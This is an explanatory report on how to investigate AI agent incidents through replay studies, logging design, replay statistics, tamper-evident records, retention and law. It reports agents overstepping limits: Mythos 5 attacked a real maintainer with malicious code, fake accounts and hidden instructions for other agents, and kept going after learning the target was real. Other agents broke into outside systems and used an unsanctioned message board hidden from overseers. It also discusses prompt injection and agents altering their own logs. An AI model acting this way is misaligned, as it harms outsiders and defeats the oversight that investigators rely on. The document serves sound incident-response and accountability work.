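The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a much more detailed replay study of one of its own incidents, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately allowed it internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code. The incident was not an injection, because nobody had planted text to steer the model.

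Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", which suggests that it attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by changing what the model had been told. They replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, starting with the summary that replaces an agent's history when its context gets too long. For every replay, they first changed misleading words such as "personas" to neutral ones such as "people".

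They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the accounts were older than the exercise, that the network connected to the live internet, and that the maintainers were not authorised targets. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. Another program simulated the tool results so that nothing reached the real internet. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

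With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

The replays show that the attack did not require the word "personas". Correcting the facts was not enough to stop it, but an explicit ban usually stopped it. The replays do not rule out a role for the false belief, because the model could still have convinced itself of it while working. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked again after each turn, the model increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated, although another model judged that the tool results supported a link to the exercise in only 1 of 25 runs. Because the stated belief grew during the attack without evidence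 to justify it, it is a poor guide to why the attack began.

Other models also received the same summaries. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, so the summary alone did not determine the outcome. This may be partly because Opus 5.5 more often suspected that its alignment was being tested, in which case its restraint might not carry over to real work.

Because the replays began just before the code submission, they do not estimate how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 original runs. The replays also started from a summary, so they can't test the effect of anything the summary left out.

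An investigator could use the same design after an injection, with benign versions of the planted lines instead of the clarifications, and count how often the harmful action recurs. Even if it never recurred, the cleanup would still be incomplete. When the models in AISI's study stopped attacking, they typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place. In the original incident, these included a public issue with hidden instructions for other AI agents.

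## What must be recorded for an investigation to be possible

Replay, attribution and tracing all depend on material saved before the incident. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wants federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs during an attack. For an AI agent, whether the logs are usable depends on the method the investigator wants to use.

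### Working backwards from the methods

| What to record | What an investigator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each model call | Replay the decision, search for minimal sufficient sets, or score sources by their effect |
| The origin of each part of the context | Connect an influential passage to a particular email or note, or check its authority |
| The model's version and settings | Replay the same agent, or separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text |
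| The arguments and results of every tool call | Identify the harmful field, find where its value came from, or replay later steps |
| The contents of memory and the lineage of each note | Trace a note to the session that created it, or find other notes from the same source |
| Permissions and approvals in force at the time | Decide whether a source had the right to determine a choice |
| Outside pages as they were when the agent read them | Find a planted line that the attacker has since removed |

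The exact context is the text the model received, including the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the role labels and the order of the parts. If the software condensed the history, the investigator needs both the original and the condensed version. *When the AI lies to its own logs* (Fortuna, 2026) argues that general audit statements are not enough. For example, "read four emails, sent one summary" would accurately describe the office assistant's run, but nobody could use it to test anything.

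Saving the full context at every step takes a lot of storage, because each context repeats most of the previous one. If every step adds $k$ tokens, then $n$ full copies contain

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 50 steps of 2,000 tokens, that is 2.55 million. Storing each piece once, with a list of which pieces went into each call and in what order, takes only 100,000 tokens plus the lists.

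*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) recommends recording where each important input came from, when the agent retrieved it, which agent used it, and whether it influenced a decision. Software can record the first three during the run. Someone has to infer whether the input influenced a decision, by replay or another method, so any value logged automatically for it is a guess.

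Goli also wants a separate policy program, rather than the model, to decide whether each action is allowed and to record its decision, the policy version and any human approval. An approval record should include what the person saw. If the office assistant's approval screen showed only the recipient and the subject, a click on "send" is not evidence that the user agreed to the copy line.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for language models and agents. The 2025 versions defined common names for details such as the model requested, the model that responded and the tools called. But they left message recording off by default, so a company could follow the standard and still have no messages to replay.

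### Why the same input can give different outputs

Most agents choose their tokens partly at random. The model gives each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, determines how strongly the software favours high scores:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose the assistant is about to either end the email's header or add a copy line, and these options have scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it adds the copy line 27% of the time, compared with 12% at 0.5. An investigator who replayed the incident at the wrong temperature would misjudge how often the planted line works.

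Setting the temperature to zero makes the software pick the highest-scoring token every time, but this doesn't remove all variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(1 + 10^{16}) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $1 + (10^{16} - 10^{16})$ gives 1. The order may vary between chips, and on the same chip it may vary with how many requests are processed together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is picked, and the rest of the output depends on that choice. This may explain some of the variation that Lin and colleagues found when they repeated questions with the model always choosing the most probable token.

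The provider may also have changed the model. A model name such as "latest" can refer to one version on the day of the incident and another a month later, so the log should record the exact version that was used. If the provider has retired that version, replays can only show how a different model responds to the same text.

### How many replays a claim needs

Because of this variation, an investigator compares rates, not single runs. Each replay gets a yes or no depending on whether the outside address appears in the copy line, and the rest of the wording doesn't matter. Suppose a real assistant, less predictable than the one in the stipulated rule, gives these results:

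| Context | Replays | Outside address copied |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with planted lines in the supplier email E and the stored note N | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| E's planted line removed | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Both planted lines removed | 30 | 0 |

Removing E's line seems to lower the rate by 20 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}} = 0.20 \pm 0.25,$$

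which runs from a fall of 45 points to a rise of 5. The results are therefore compatible with E's line having no effect. If 120 replays of each version gave the same percentages, the interval would run from a fall of 8 points to a fall of 32, and the investigator could conclude that the line mattered.

Zero leaks in 30 replays does not prove that the cleaned context is safe. An assistant that leaked 9.5% of the time would still have a 5% chance of not leaking in any of them. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the investigator would need 299 replays without a leak.

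It takes fewer runs to restore a planted line to a clean context than to remove it from the original. Suppose N alone produces the address 40% of the time, and the two lines act independently. For the combined rate to be 60%, E alone must produce it a third of the time, since

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac13\right)(1 - 0.4) = 0.6.$$

E's effect is then 33 points when N is absent and 20 when N is present. An investigator who wants at least an 80% chance of detecting this effect needs about 100 replays of each version when removing the line, but about 20 of each when restoring it.

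Testing many sources creates false alarms. If an investigator tests 40 harmless sources and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, about two will appear to have influenced the decision by chance. The investigator can retest these with new replays, or require stronger evidence from the start. Running the different versions in mixed order also helps, so that a change at the provider partway through the tests affects all versions equally.

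Even exact leak rates would not show whether E's line made the difference in the original run. Out of 100 runs with the original context, about 60 leak, and about 40 would leak without that line. If the line never prevents a leak, it made the difference in about 20 of the 60, so the chance that the actual leak depended on it is about one in three. More replays would only make that estimate more precise.

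### Replaying without repeating the harm

A replay with live tools could send the summary to the attacker again. It could also give the wrong answer, because the web page that produced N may have changed. If the attacker has since removed the planted line, the replayed assistant would find a harmless page, and the investigator might rule the page out.

The replay software should therefore answer the agent's tool calls from the record. When the assistant looks up the manager, it gets the directory entry it got the first time. When it calls `send_email`, the software saves the call and returns the usual confirmation without sending anything.

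This works as long as the agent makes the same calls. If E's planted line is removed, the agent might search for an older email that it never opened in the original run, and the record has no result for that search. The investigator can supply one from a saved copy of the mailbox or have a program invent a plausible one. An invented result could itself change what the agent does, or lead the agent to suspect a test and behave better than usual. The investigator should report how many replays needed invented results and check whether the conclusion holds without them.

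### Proving that nobody changed the record

After a leak, the company, its software supplier and the model's provider may each have reasons to want the log changed. The agent may also be able to alter the log, especially if it can run commands on the computer where the log is stored. A separate program should therefore run between the model and its tools and write the log to storage that the agent can't reach.

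A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each entry $r_i$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i).$$

If someone edits entry 3, $h_3$ no longer matches, and neither does any later fingerprint. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain after the edit, or delete entries from the end, leaving a shorter chain that still looks valid. To guard against this, the logging program regularly sends the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to an outside party. Anyone can then check the log against those copies, although entries written since the last copy was sent remain unprotected.

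Attestation can reveal whether someone replaced the logging program itself. A chip in the computer measures which software is running and signs the result, so an outsider can check that it was the expected program. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) describes a proposal for agents to also sign the messages they send each other. A signature identifies the key that signed a message, but it is still valid if a planted line deceived the agent that sent it.

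None of these techniques can show that the record is complete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goli, an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Even a perfect hash chain of the approved channels would have left out that board. One partial check is to compare the log with records that someone else keeps. For example, if the mail server sent 41 messages for the assistant and the log contains 40 calls to `send_email`, the log is missing the action that sent at least one message.

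An investigator can also misread an unchanged record, for example by taking the agent's stated reasons at face value.

### Privacy, retention and cost

A full record of the office assistant contains everything it read, including suppliers' prices, colleagues' mail and any passwords sent by email. That makes the log a target for thieves and a burden under privacy law. Deleting it early reduces both problems, but some incidents come to light late. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and opened non-public files. Nobody notified the agency responsible, Services Australia, until 10 September, 84 days later.

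A company can't rely on its model provider to keep the evidence that long. As of 2025, OpenAI kept text sent through its developer interface for up to 30 days by default, and some customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Even a longer log from the provider would leave out what happened in the company's own tools and memory.

Memory needs its own retention rule, because a planted note can take effect long after the session that created it. If the company deletes session logs after 90 days but keeps notes indefinitely, it will eventually have notes that nobody can trace. It should keep at least the source text and lineage of each note for as long as the note, or anything derived from it, remains in use.

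Redaction protects privacy but interferes with replay. If every address in the log is replaced with the same mark, the replayed assistant can't copy the outside address, and the investigator can't tell it from the manager's. Giving each address its own consistent substitute keeps them distinguishable, although a model may still react differently to an invented name than to the real one. Keeping only fingerprints protects privacy better, but the investigator can't recover E from its fingerprint. The fingerprint can only confirm that a copy of E later obtained from the supplier has the same text.

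Another option is to encrypt each entry with its own key and build the hash chain from the encrypted text. Destroying a key then makes that entry unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The company could give the keys to a separate department that releases them only for an investigation.

Goli argues that an agent that summarises public documents needs less logging than one that can move money or send messages outside the company. That is a sensible way to limit costs, but the amount of logging should also depend on where the agent's output goes. If the summarising agent saves notes that the office assistant later reads, a line planted in a public document can reach the assistant through the agent with less logging.

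### What the law requires

The broadest logging rule is *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications, like the one in David C's example of a CV with hidden instructions. An assistant that only summarises supplier emails would probably not be high-risk.

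These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The European Union postponed them in an amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervision. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then.

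Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves most of the log's contents open. It sets a minimum list only for systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, and even those systems must log input data only for searches that produced a match. A provider could therefore comply without saving an agent's full context. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

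Article 73, the Act's incident rule, comes closer to addressing causation. Under the 2024 text, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after learning of the incident. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence, but the rule only requires a link between the system and the harm. In the CV example, a provider could establish that the hiring system wrongly rejected other candidates without identifying the line that caused the rejections.

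The two US state laws cover far fewer companies and incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. An ordinary leak of a company's emails does not qualify. The report must briefly describe the incident and explain why it qualifies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report. Neither law requires a developer to identify which text caused a model's action.

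Voluntary US guidance makes that question more important than the laws do. In October 2026, the standards institute NIST, with the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which uses "super intelligence" to mean highly capable AI. One of its ten practices, which are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such AI agents, is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. A footnote classes actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident.

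An organisation that follows this definition can't classify an incident without establishing what caused the agent's actions. Finding a planted line isn't enough, since the agent may have ignored it. The definition also gives a developer a motive to blame any suspicious line it finds, because an injection reflects less badly on the model than an attack that nobody instructed. Investigators can test whether the line mattered by replaying the run several times without it, but only if someone saved the context. If the agent acts the same way in most of those replays, the injection is a poor explanation.

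NIST has not yet settled how to handle such cases. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection and an update to its general incident response guide as future work. In slides for the workshop, held in May, NIST proposed separate projects for attacks on AI systems and for harm from misuse or malfunction. A planted email that makes an authorised assistant leak a summary could fall under either project.
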